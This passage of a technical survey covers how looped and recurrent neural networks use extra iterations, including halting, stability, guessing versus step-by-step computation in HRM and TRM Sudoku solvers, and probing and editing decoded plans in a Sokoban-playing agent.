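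Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, made stopping a matter of chance. At iteration n the network outputs a probability λ(n) of stopping there, given that it has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at iteration n is therefore

p(n) = λ(n) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(n−1)).

If λ is always 0.2, the network stops at the first iteration with probability 0.2, at the second with 0.16 and at the third with 0.128. Training minimizes the average error, weighted by these probabilities, and keeps the probabilities close to a distribution the designer chooses.

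Learned halting saves computation on easy inputs and can stop a network before further iterations make its answer worse. But it does not make later iterations useful, and a network that learned when to stop on easy puzzles may stop at the wrong time on hard ones.

### Harder puzzles and larger puzzles

Prefix sums and mazes have a weakness as tests because the harder problems are also larger. A network may fail on a large maze because its layers handle unfamiliar sizes badly, in which case running it longer would not help. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) separated difficulty from size by keeping the input size fixed and raising only the number of steps a standard algorithm would need.

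| Task | Fixed input | Training difficulty | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 9-by-9 grid | 20%, 35% or 50% of cells blank | 70% blank |
| Which nodes of a graph can be reached from a start node | 16 nodes | Farthest reachable node 2 or 3 links away | 12 links |
| Binary addition | Two 32-bit numbers | Longest run of carries 2 or 4 | 28 |

The networks were trained with 16 iterations on 800 examples per difficulty level and tested with up to 128 iterations. Networks that had mastered the training sizes could not solve the task at all on graphs with more nodes, but some of them did well on graphs of the same size that were deeper than those in training.

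Viakhirev and colleagues propose four criteria for judging whether a network uses extra iterations usefully and safely. Each is meant to exclude a false positive.

| Criterion | What a tester should find | False positive it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation by iteration | On puzzles harder than any in training, accuracy rises as the network runs past its training length | Training happened to cover the harder puzzles too, and extra iterations add nothing |
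| Adaptive stabilization | The answer stops changing later on harder puzzles, and is correct when it stops | The hidden state just moves for longer on harder inputs |
| Incremental computation | The correct answer rises steadily in the network's ranking of possible answers | The network guesses at the first iteration and then polishes the guess |
| Convergent answer | Further iterations neither change the answer nor make it worse | The answer decays with time, or freezes while the state is still moving |

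The last criterion isn't enough without the other three, because a network that freezes on the same wrong answer for every puzzle also meets it. Meeting all four still doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. For example, a network that fills dead ends could meet all four on mazes without loops.

Viakhirev and colleagues' network met all four on Sudoku. On puzzles one difficulty level beyond its training, it solved 19% after 16 iterations and 34% with more iterations. Its answers settled after about 3 iterations on the easiest puzzles and about 20 on the hardest.

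The 34% counts any valid grid as a solution, and with that many blanks, only about 6% of the puzzles have a unique solution. The network matched the grid that the puzzle came from in 6.2% of cases, so most of its successes were on puzzles with several solutions. Such puzzles are still hard to fill in legally, and nearly all the other designs in the comparison solved at most 1% of them. But this is a different skill from deducing the only possible digit for each cell, which is what people usually mean by solving a Sudoku.

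### Settling, marginal and drifting networks

To explain why some networks benefit from extra iterations and others get worse, Viakhirev and colleagues measured what happens to a tiny change in the hidden state. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which such a change grows. After k iterations, a change of size ε has become roughly

ε × e^(λk),

as long as it remains small. They call a network *settling* if λ is below −0.05, *drifting* if it is above 0.05 and *marginal* if it lies between.

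Their Sudoku network has a λ of −0.06, so a small change shrinks to about 5% of its size over 50 iterations. The main cause is an extra term in the training loss, the fixed-point objective, which penalizes the size of the last update, ‖z(T) − z(T−1)‖. This pushes the network towards a state that the next iteration would not change. Without this term, λ rose to +0.10, so a small change would grow about 150-fold over 50 iterations. The network still learned the training puzzles perfectly, but its best accuracy on the harder ones fell from 34% to 3%.

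Removing the objective also changed what the network learned to do in its first 16 iterations, which is no longer than it ran in training. After those iterations, the second network solved only 1% of the harder puzzles, against 19% for the network trained with the objective, so it was not simply reaching good answers and then drifting away from them.

Drift is clearer on the graph task. The network trained without the fixed-point objective reached 97% on the first unseen level, slightly more than the 92% of the network trained with it. But by 128 iterations it had lost up to 37 points on one of the difficulty levels, while the other network's accuracy held steady. Adding the fixed-point objective to a generic looped network raised its accuracy on additions at the first unseen level from 12% to 88%. The network also kept its accuracy when it ran for long, whereas without the objective it had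 lost most of it.

The penalty has to act on the hidden state. When Viakhirev and colleagues penalized only changes in the decoded answer, the network solved none of the harder Sudokus, and on graphs it reached a good answer and then lost it. The penalty can also be too strong. At 20 times the usual weight, the Sudoku network settled quickly and learned its training puzzles perfectly, but it solved none of the harder ones, presumably because it settled before it could finish a long deduction.

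They retrained the addition network with only eight iterations. Extra iterations then helped on problems about as deep as the training length, but hardly at all on deeper ones. The network solved more than half of the problems with 16-position carries in only one of 25 training runs, and never did so with 28-position carries. Their results therefore do not show a network running its procedure indefinitely.

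### Why a settled answer stays the same

A short proof shows when more iterations cannot change an answer. It uses three quantities:

- the displacement d(t) = ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖, which is how far the hidden state moves in one iteration;
- the remaining path length R(t) = d(t) + d(t+1) + d(t+2) + …, the total distance it will still travel;
- the decision margin m(t), the largest distance such that every state closer than this to z(t) decodes to the same answer.

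The claim is that if R(t) < m(t), the answer at iteration t is final. To prove it, take any later iteration s. The straight-line distance between two points is never more than the length of a path between them, so

‖z(s) − z(t)‖ ≤ d(t) + … + d(s−1) ≤ R(t) < m(t).

So the state z(s) is still within the margin around z(t), where every state decodes to the same answer. Since s could be any later iteration, the answer never changes after iteration t.

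For example, suppose the next displacement is 0.1 and each one after it is 0.8 times the one before. The remaining path is

0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

The answer is safe if the margin is 0.6, but the proof does not yet guarantee this if the margin is 0.3. After three more iterations the remaining path is 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256, and the answer is safe from then on, provided the margin is still 0.3.

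An answer can still change after staying the same for many iterations. Suppose the state moves 0.01 per iteration in a straight line towards the boundary with another answer, 1 unit away. The answer stays the same for 100 iterations and then flips. This can happen even if the steps keep shrinking, as long as they shrink slowly enough. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Stopping a network when its answer stops changing can therefore miss a later change.

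Applying the proof takes care because R(t) includes displacements that have not happened yet. A tester can measure how fast the displacements have shrunk so far but has to assume that this trend will continue. The assumption held up well in practice. Among 164 networks that had learned their task, Viakhirev and colleagues found 17 that settled, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points when run for longer. About 30% of the marginal networks and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than 10 points.

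The proof doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so it applies equally to a wrong one. A network can settle firmly on a grid with two sevens in the same row, and the same inequality guarantees that it will never correct the mistake. Viakhirev and colleagues built a network with this fault by removing the connections that let each Sudoku cell exchange information with its row, column and box. It settled faster than any other version but solved no puzzles. Settling therefore makes it safe to run a network longer, but whether that is useful depends on the state the network settles into.

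### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model

Much of the recent work on looped puzzle solvers concerns two small networks from 2025. Guan Wang, Jin Li and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, which has 27 million parameters and two hidden states, one fast and one slow. The fast state updates several times, using the puzzle and the slow state, and then the slow state updates once. A few of these cycles form a *segment*. The network runs for up to 16 segments and decodes its answer from the slow state. Training compares the answer with the correct solution after every segment, but computes gradients only through the segment's last updates. The designers justified this shortcut by assuming that the state approaches a fixed point. Trained on 1,000 puzzles and many transformed copies of them, HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a large collection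 of very hard puzzles.

In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified this design and criticized HRM's reliance on analogies with the brain and on fixed-point theorems that do not quite apply to it. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with two states, a current answer y and a scratchpad z. It updates z six times and then y once, and does this three times per segment, which makes 21 uses of the network per segment and 336 over 16 segments. With about 5 million parameters, TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a version with 7 million parameters solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

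TRM also has a halting output that learns to predict whether the current answer is exactly right (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*). During training, this prediction determines when the network moves on to the next puzzle, but in evaluation the network runs all 16 segments regardless.

Sixteen segments are often too few for Sudoku. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran two versions of TRM for 512 segments on 1,000 especially hard puzzles. Glass and colleagues tested their own variant, which keeps a single hidden state and averages the network's outputs over time, on all 422,786 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles.

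| Network | Solved after 16 segments | Solved after a longer run |
|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention layers | 59.2% | 87.5% (512 segments) |
| TRM without attention | 74.4% | 91.9% (512 segments) |
| Single-state variant | 91.2% | 96.7% (64 segments) |

These gains are larger than those the Sokoban agent gets from thinking steps. Each TRM version later solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles it had not solved after 16 segments. The version with attention almost never overthought. Of the 875 puzzles it solved at some point, it lost the answer to 16 and had recovered all 16 by the end. These runs test whether the networks benefit from more time, but because the test puzzles are of the same kind as the training puzzles, they don't test whether the networks can go from easy puzzles to hard ones.

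Being able to run for very long is not enough by itself for a network to solve new puzzles. Hakimi (2026), in *Form Follows Function*, trained a related network on 3.8 million different puzzles with about 20 outer iterations, ran it for up to about 20,000, and reported 97.5% on Sudoku-Extreme. When Glass and colleagues retrained it on the 1,000 puzzles that HRM and TRM use, it learned them all but solved only about 20% of the test set.

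### Step-by-step computation or guessing

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error on an individual puzzle typically fell quickly to a moderate level, stayed there for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once. The average error across puzzles still falls smoothly from one segment to the next, as if the network were gradually refining its answer. Sudden drops can produce this smooth average if they happen at different times on different puzzles.

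Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing. They found that its state can settle at a wrong fixed point, temporarily or permanently, and that the starting state can determine whether it ends up at a right or a wrong one. HRM is therefore not path independent. More guesses improve its accuracy, as expected if it is guessing. Relabelling a puzzle's digits gives an equivalent puzzle that HRM treats as new, and voting over such copies raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding votes from ten saved versions of the network and retraining it with some partly solved puzzles raised accuracy to 96.9%.

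HRM sometimes failed on a Sudoku with a single blank cell, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. It had trained only on very hard puzzles and had not learned to keep a solved grid unchanged. Adding easier, partly solved puzzles to its training removed the problem.

"Guessing" may be too strong a word for the sudden drops. A decoded answer shows only what the decoder can extract, so the network might be ruling out possibilities in its hidden state long before a complete solution appears. A person solving a hard Sudoku by pure logic may also finish suddenly, because one late deduction can make it possible to fill in all the remaining cells.

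The movement of the hidden state is more direct evidence, and it also shows little sign that TRM approaches a solution gradually. Krishna and colleagues aligned TRM's runs at the moment each puzzle was solved. Before that moment, the state moved by about the same amount in every segment. It made an unusually large jump as the solution appeared, then slowed by more than a factor of ten. After 16 segments, the puzzles that TRM would solve later looked much like the ones it would never solve. The puzzles it never solved were also rated no harder in the dataset than the rest. If TRM were working through a chain of deductions, puzzles with longer chains should take it longer.

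Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe HRM as refining its solution step by step. When they froze its slow state near the start of Sudoku runs, the share of correct cells fell by 9.1 points, while freezing it halfway through did little damage. Copying a later state into an earlier segment helped slightly, and copying an earlier state into a later segment hurt. These experiments show that the slow state carries the developing solution and that later versions are better. But the results are averages over many puzzles, so they fit equally well with sudden jumps that come at different times in different puzzles. On mazes, HRM mostly settled on its route after the first update.

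TRM gains even less from its loop on ARC-AGI-1. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) decoded its answer after each step. It solved 38.25% of the tasks after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, the last step used in training. Two further steps added nothing. TRM seems to guess an answer in the first step and then refine it slightly. Voting over 1,000 transformed copies of each task raised accuracy far more, from 29.25% to 40%.

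A looped network can nevertheless learn to work step by step. When Viakhirev and colleagues trained a TRM-style network on addition, its answers to problems with a run of 16 carries settled after about 15 iterations, close to one iteration per carry. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) applies the same kind of check to Sudoku, comparing the time a network takes with the length of the chain of deductions a board requires. In one network the correlation was 0.85, which is what step-by-step deduction would produce. A second network with a tenth of the parameters solved 80% of the boards at its first stage and had a correlation of only 0.32, yet it was more accurate at every chain length. A looped network therefore doesn't need to work step by step to be highly accurate, and whether it does can't be determined from its design or score.

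Designers can also force the steps to be deductions. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) built a network that carries an explicit list of the digits still possible in each Sudoku cell from one pass to the next. Each pass removes digits. If the puzzle is still unsolved and no contradiction has appeared, a hand-written search procedure picks a digit for one undecided cell, and the next pass begins. The network solved 99.999% of Sudoku-Extreme and gave a wrong answer in 4 of 1.27 million evaluations. The system clearly searches, because its designers wrote the search procedure. But each pass itself loops 16 times, and what happens inside it is as hard to interpret as in TRM. With one iteration per pass instead of 16, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%.

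### Steering a loop without retraining

If a looped network spends much of its time near wrong answers, an outside push might move it away from them. Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* on three looped networks, including TRM, without changing their weights. They had noticed that once a network solves a Sudoku, the hidden states of cells with the same digit are close together and those of cells with different digits are apart. So while the network remained uncertain, they decoded its predictions at each iteration and pushed apart the hidden states of blank cells with different predictions.

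The push clearly improved accuracy in four of the six combinations of network and task, and slightly in a fifth. In those four, it helped more than either running longer or picking the best of several runs. The frozen weights could therefore produce solutions that the networks did not reach without the push. But Kamiya and colleagues designed the push and tuned its four settings on validation puzzles, so the improvement comes from the network and the push together.

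Changing the size of the steps does much less. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Recursive Reasoning in Looped Transformers*, multiplied each update by a factor η:

z(t+1) = z(t) + η(t) × (f(z(t), x) − z(t)).

Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary loop. The method raises η when recent updates point in a consistent direction and lowers it when they fluctuate. It improved accuracy from 89.67% to 90.07% on Sudoku and from 78.8% to 79.0% on mazes. A constant η of 1.2 lowered Sudoku accuracy to 85.43%, so taking larger steps does not replace taking more steps.

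Damping helps far more when the network trains with it. In the single-state variant that Glass and colleagues built, each new state is partly an average of earlier outputs, and removing this averaging lowered test accuracy from 91.2% to 55.0%. In *Recursive Inference Machines for Neural Reasoning*, Komisarczyk, Mathur and colleagues (2026) also improved on TRM by blending each new state with the old one. They compare TRM's loop to a sampling method that keeps proposing new candidates but omits the usual step of weighing them against the evidence. This analogy is consistent with the network guessing repeatedly, but it is based on the loop's equations, and they did not test whether a trained TRM represents candidates this way.

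## Reading a plan from activations and testing whether it drives behaviour

Unlike a looped puzzle solver, the Sokoban network outputs only its next move, so anything it has worked out about later moves stays in its memory. Bush and colleagues designed a procedure for reading those later moves and testing whether they matter. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The procedure has one step for each condition:

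1. Choose concepts that a planner would need in this environment, and train linear probes to read them from the network's activations.
2. Watch how the decoded plan changes while the network runs, and look for signs that the network drops or improves bad plans.
3. Change the plan inside the network, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

The procedure depends on guessing which concepts the network uses to plan. If the network uses different ones, the probes will fail to detect a plan, so their failure is weak evidence that the network does not plan.

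### Two concepts for every square

Only the agent and the boxes move in Sokoban, and what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it. Bush and colleagues therefore chose two concepts that apply to single squares:

- *Agent Approach Direction* records whether the agent will step onto the square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will do so next.
- *Box Push Direction* records whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

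Each concept gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. Suppose the agent is about to push a box two squares to the right and then one square down onto a target. For Box Push Direction, the box's current square and the next one to the right are labelled "right", the corner square is labelled "down", and the target is labelled "never" because the box stays there. After the first push, the starting square becomes "never" too, unless another box will cross it later.

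These labels depend on what the agent does, so the researchers let it play to the end, then go back and label every square at every step. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict this particular agent's behaviour, including its mistakes.

### Probes, scores and baselines

A 1×1 probe predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds for that square. With five labels, it has 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also receives the numbers for the eight surrounding squares, so it has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on about 107,000 positions from 3,000 episodes and tested them on about 26,000 positions from 1,000 other episodes. Because the probes have few weights relative to the amount of training data, they have little capacity to memorize levels.

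Accuracy would be a misleading score because nothing will happen on most squares. The detailed results imply that about 80% of the agent labels and 90% of the box labels are "never". A probe that always predicted "never" would therefore be about 90% accurate on boxes without extracting any information about the plan.

The F1 score avoids this problem. For each label, it combines precision (the share of the probe's uses of the label that are correct) with recall (the share of squares with that label that the probe finds):

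F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The probe that always predicts "never" has an F1 of about 0.95 for that label and 0 for the other four, which gives a macro F1 of 0.19. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) also uses F1 for its language model probes, because invalid actions often made up over 90% of the labels.

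A probe might also work out the answer by itself from information about the board. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes of the same two sizes on the raw observation, which gives seven numbers per square to identify what is on it. Averaging the F1 scores that they report for each label gives these macro F1 scores:

| Concept and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
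|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The network's activations are far more informative than the raw board. Access to neighbouring squares doubles the baseline scores but adds at most eight points to the scores from activations, so the network stores most of the information about a square at that square's own position.

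However, the raw board is a weak baseline. A linear probe can't trace a route around a wall, and almost any network that passes information between squares would make the task easier. An untrained DRC with random weights would be a stronger baseline, because it would show how much the architecture alone lets a probe read.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as a sequence of actions, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained larger probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole cell state. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of moves, although a linear probe would miss a sequence stored in a nonlinear form.

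A map of box pushes is nearly a complete plan, but the agent also needs to know which box to push first and how to walk from one box to the next, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probes read 192 numbers per square, taken from both parts of the state in all three layers. On the hard levels, the probes' F1 scores were 86.4% for box directions, 72.3% for agent directions and 74.2% for the box that the agent would push next.

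The box probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A typical training level takes 30 steps to solve, and a network that represented only its next few moves could not produce this result. But the figure covers only pushes that took place, and a probe could reach it while also predicting many that never happened. It therefore has to be read together with the F1 score, which counts those errors.

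### Watching the plan form

For the second step, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps (15 ticks) at the start of 1,000 episodes. After each tick they decoded the plan with 1×1 probes and compared it with what the agent did once it could move. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe likewise decoded longer and more accurate plans.

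The score measures agreement between the plan and the agent's later behaviour, so it would also rise if the agent settled firmly on a bad plan. The fact that the agent solves more levels after thinking steps is better evidence that the later plans are improvements. The probes may also have been less accurate in the first few ticks, because Bush and colleagues trained theirs on states from the last tick of each game step, and Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of every episode out of their training data. Training a new probe for each tick would show how much of the rise is due to the probes' training data.

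A more controlled experiment varied the distance a plan had to cover. Bush and colleagues built levels with a corridor that has a box and a target at its far end and another target at its entrance. The agent starts next to a second box, which is beside the entrance target. Pushing this second box straight onto the entrance target earns a reward but blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way first. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels.

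Four more squares of corridor therefore require about one more step, or three ticks, as expected if the network traces the route back from the far end at slightly more than one square per tick. The decoded plans in the longest corridors fit this account. After the third tick, the plan was still to push the box onto the entrance target. A path then grew back from the far end, and when it reached the entrance, the first move changed.

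These levels also help show that the probe decodes the agent's own plan. Many Sokoban levels have one sensible route, so a probe might decode the obvious solution rather than what the agent intends to do. Here the probe decoded a mistake, the same one the agent makes when it has no time to think. The experiment is weaker evidence that the network compares alternatives, since any signal from the far end of the corridor would take longer to arrive if the corridor were longer.

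Much of the other evidence about how plans form is visual. Bush and colleagues drew an arrow on every square where the probe predicted a push, and tracked the arrows over time. In some levels, a chain of arrows starts at a box and lengthens towards a target. In others, it starts at a target and grows backwards, sometimes until it meets a chain coming from a box. Several chains may grow during the same tick.

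The pictures also show plans changing. In one level, the network first planned to push a box along the shortest route, down through a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the network switched to a longer route around the corridor. In another level, the network planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them and left the target for the box that could not reach any other.

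The network also formed plans on boards unlike any in training. It connected boxes to targets on boards with six boxes and on boards with the agent removed, although without the agent it sometimes lost the plan after many steps. When a new wall blocked a planned route mid-level, the network found another. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples. Bush and colleagues conjecture that in the other two the network treated the existing route as finished.

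These pictures are suggestive but weak evidence for a general method. The researchers designed the levels by hand to make plans easy to see and selected five examples of each pattern. The sequences come from different layers (the first, second or third), and some advance by ticks while others advance by whole game steps. With so many sequences to choose from, a few could look like an orderly search even if most did not. Chains might also appear to grow from both ends just because squares near boxes and targets are easier to predict and the probe gets them right first.

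Counts on randomly chosen levels would be more convincing. A researcher could measure how often a new arrow extends a chain from a box or a target, then compare this with the rate when the same arrows appear in random order. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the Sokoban findings into separately checkable claims, including four about how plans form. Bush and colleagues measured the first, gradual refinement over ticks, across many episodes. The evidence for the other three (revision of bad routes, growth from both ends and parallel growth) is mainly the pictures.

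### Writing a different plan into the network

If the decoded plan drives behaviour, writing a different plan into the network should make the agent follow the new plan. A 1×1 probe makes this possible because it contains a vector of 32 numbers for each label. The further a square's cell state points along the vector for "left", the higher the probe scores that label. Bush and colleagues chose which squares to change and added the vector for the desired label to the cell state at each one.

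The researchers did this in two kinds of level, each with a short route and a long route. In the first kind, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can be pushed to its target by either route. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares along the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had moved there. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length.

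| Layer changed | Agent path, probe vectors | Agent path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each kind were rotated and reflected versions of only 25 designs. The random vectors also did surprisingly well on agent paths. At the third layer, their success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 38 points, so some random vectors must have worked often. This is probably because these levels offer only two routes, and anything that disturbs the short one may send the agent down the other.

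When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and marked only the start of the long way, success fell much more for agent paths than for box routes. The box result therefore depended less on blocking the alternative, and random vectors almost never produced it. For both reasons, the box result at the third layer is more persuasive than the agent result, even though its success rate was lower (80.6% compared with 98.8%).

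Interventions that make the agent play better are harder to explain as side effects of a disturbance. Bush and colleagues built another 200 levels with the blocked-corridor design. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. The researchers then gave it no thinking steps but added an arrow to its plan at the corridor entrance, marking that it would step in there. The agent would otherwise have needed extra time to reach this part of the plan. With the arrow added, it could solve levels that it otherwise always failed.

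The entrance arrow worked very well in the second layer. An arrow on the nearby box, marking a push out of the way, did no better than random vectors in the second layer but much better than the entrance arrow in the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves in the second layer or as information passes to the third. This experiment gives the most direct evidence linking thinking time to the decoded plan, because the researchers replaced the extra computation with part of its presumed result.

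### The smallest edit that changes a plan

Adding a probe's vector once is crude because it ignores how strongly the square's activations already encode the label. Taufeeque and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level. Let h be the activations at a square, p the probe's vector for the desired direction, and α the target score. The current score is the dot product h·p.

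The smallest change has to point along p, since any other component would make the change larger without raising the score. The new activations are therefore h′ = h + cp for some number c, and the new score is

h′·p = h·p + c|p|².

Setting this equal to α gives c = (α − h·p) / |p|². If the score is already above α, the rule changes nothing. In one line,

h′ = h + (p / |p|²) × max(0, α − h·p).

For example, suppose h·p = 4, α = 30 and |p|² = 2. The rule adds (30 − 4) / 2 = 13 times p, and the new score is 4 + 13 × 2 = 30. Adding p once would raise the score only to 6. For direction probes, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other four labels to zero.

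They tested this edit on positions from ordinary hard levels instead of specially built ones. At each position, three other directions are possible. The average score is how often the box or agent goes the chosen way, with each direction counted as a separate attempt. The agent tended not to follow edits that would create a simple deadlock, such as a box pushed against a wall it would later have to leave. The researchers therefore added a best-case score, which counts a success if at least one of the three directions works without such a deadlock.

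| Edited concept | Average score | Best-case score | Expected from three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent directions | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |

The last column shows the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent. For a success rate of 49.3%, this is 1 − 0.507³, or 87.0%. The best-case scores are close to these values, so the jump from 49.3% to 82.5% is not in itself evidence that the failures were sensible refusals. Measuring success rates separately for harmless and harmful directions would test that explanation.

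Best-case scoring also doesn't measure how often an operator could get a particular direction. Even the average score covers only the edited move, so a success does not show that the agent followed a whole new plan or solved the level. The shortcut levels test whole routes, but they are much simpler. Both experiments show that changing the box plan changes what the agent does.

The results for agent directions seem to conflict, with 98.8% success in the shortcut levels and 7.1% on the hard ones. This may be partly because the agent's planned path matters only while it is walking freely. When the agent is pushing a box, the plan for the box determines where the agent goes. The shortcut levels test a long free walk, whereas the hard levels include many pushes. The probe's vector was also a poor way to change the agent's direction, since Taufeeque and colleagues reached 53.2% in *Path Channels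 and Plan Extension Kernels* by changing individual channels directly.

Editing the plan in the network's memory can change the agent's behaviour, but the edited plan does not always last because the network keeps revising it based on the board. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used box-direction edits to steer the agent for four steps along a roundabout route. When they stopped editing, the network found a shorter route and followed it. In a level with two equally good paths, a single round of edits at the first step determined which path the agent took. The researchers suggest that the roundabout plan did not last because they had edited only the box's current square, and the activations at other squares still contradicted the plan.

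### Plan quality and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues also followed the decoded plans through training. They saved the network every million game steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes for each version, because the labels depend on the agent's behaviour. They then compared the macro F1 of each version's probes with how many more of 1,000 medium levels that version solved when given five thinking steps. The two correlated strongly in all three layers. Versions whose plans improved most between the first and fifteenth tick also tended to gain the most levels.

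We would expect this if thinking steps help by improving the plan, but we would also expect it of almost any two abilities that develop during the same part of training. Comparing networks from different training runs after the same amount of training would reduce this problem. The measure of benefit also counts levels gained but not levels lost.

Low probe scores early in training are also hard to interpret, because an agent that has barely learned the game moves erratically, and no probe can predict erratic moves well, whatever the network represents. The correlation adds to the evidence from the interventions but would be weak evidence without them.

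### Other networks and other games

Bush and colleagues also trained a nine-layer DRC(9,1) and a one-layer DRC(1,9), and the procedure found similar plans in both. In each network, plans became more accurate during thinking steps, and probe vectors steered behaviour better than random vectors. But five thinking steps let the DRC(9,1) solve an extra 5.3% of medium levels and the DRC(1,9) only an extra 0.8%. The DRC(1,9) result shows that a plan can become more accurate without helping the agent solve many more levels.

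In the small DRC(1,1), Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe reached an F1 of 72.3%. It predicted near-future pushes well and distant ones less well. The decoded plans grew during thinking steps in this network too, so this kind of refinement does not require several layers or several ticks per step.

A network can have a readable long-term plan without benefiting from extra time, although the DRC shows both. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on all the layers of their residual network. The probe reached an F1 of 84.5% for box directions. This network has no memory between moves, so it computes the plan from scratch at every game step, and its plans do not improve as the episode goes on.

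The plan still forms gradually within a single pass. Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block residual network and found that the probe for box moves improved until about the tenth block and the probe for agent moves until about the sixteenth. They suggest that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent should walk. Interventions on both concepts were very successful after the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks.

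Evidence from outside Sokoban is more limited. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food while ghosts chase it. They first probed for Agent Approach Direction and found little sign of it. After some experimentation, they could decode a version limited to the next 16 steps. The 3×3 probe did much better than the 1×1 probe for this concept, so the information may be spread over neighbouring squares. Alternatively, the network may represent something else that correlates with this concept.

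*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post about the same research, favours the second reading. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps. Bush and colleagues describe this as forward planning with a changing horizon, unlike the Sokoban plans, which run to the end of the level. But they settled on the 16-step concept after another had failed, and their Mini PacMan results are probe scores and examples, without interventions. So far, these results show only that the network represents some of its future path.

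The blog post also describes a DRC trained to solve mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. Its convolutional layers can process a board of any size, and a probe can decode a path from them even when the board is too large for the network's output stage. Given enough extra computation, the network formed paths through example mazes of up to 199 by 199 squares. This resembles the easy-to-hard results for looped networks, but the researchers trained this network to act and then used a probe to read the route from its memory.

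### How a probe can mislead

A probe can score well for several reasons other than the network using a plan, and a bad score does not rule out that it uses one. Each problem leaves signs that a tester can look for.

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The probe works out the answer by itself | A probe on the raw input or on an untrained network scores almost as well |
| One label dominates the data | Accuracy is high but macro F1 is low |
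| The probe reads the obvious solution to the level | It predicts good moves where the agent goes on to make mistakes |
| The probe reads something that correlates with the concept | The score drops on examples where the two come apart |
| The network stores the information but does not use it | Editing along the probe's vector changes behaviour no more than a random edit |
| The network uses the information in a form that the probe cannot read | A nonlinear probe, a larger probe or a different concept succeeds |
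| The score misses what matters for the task | Networks with equal scores behave very differently |

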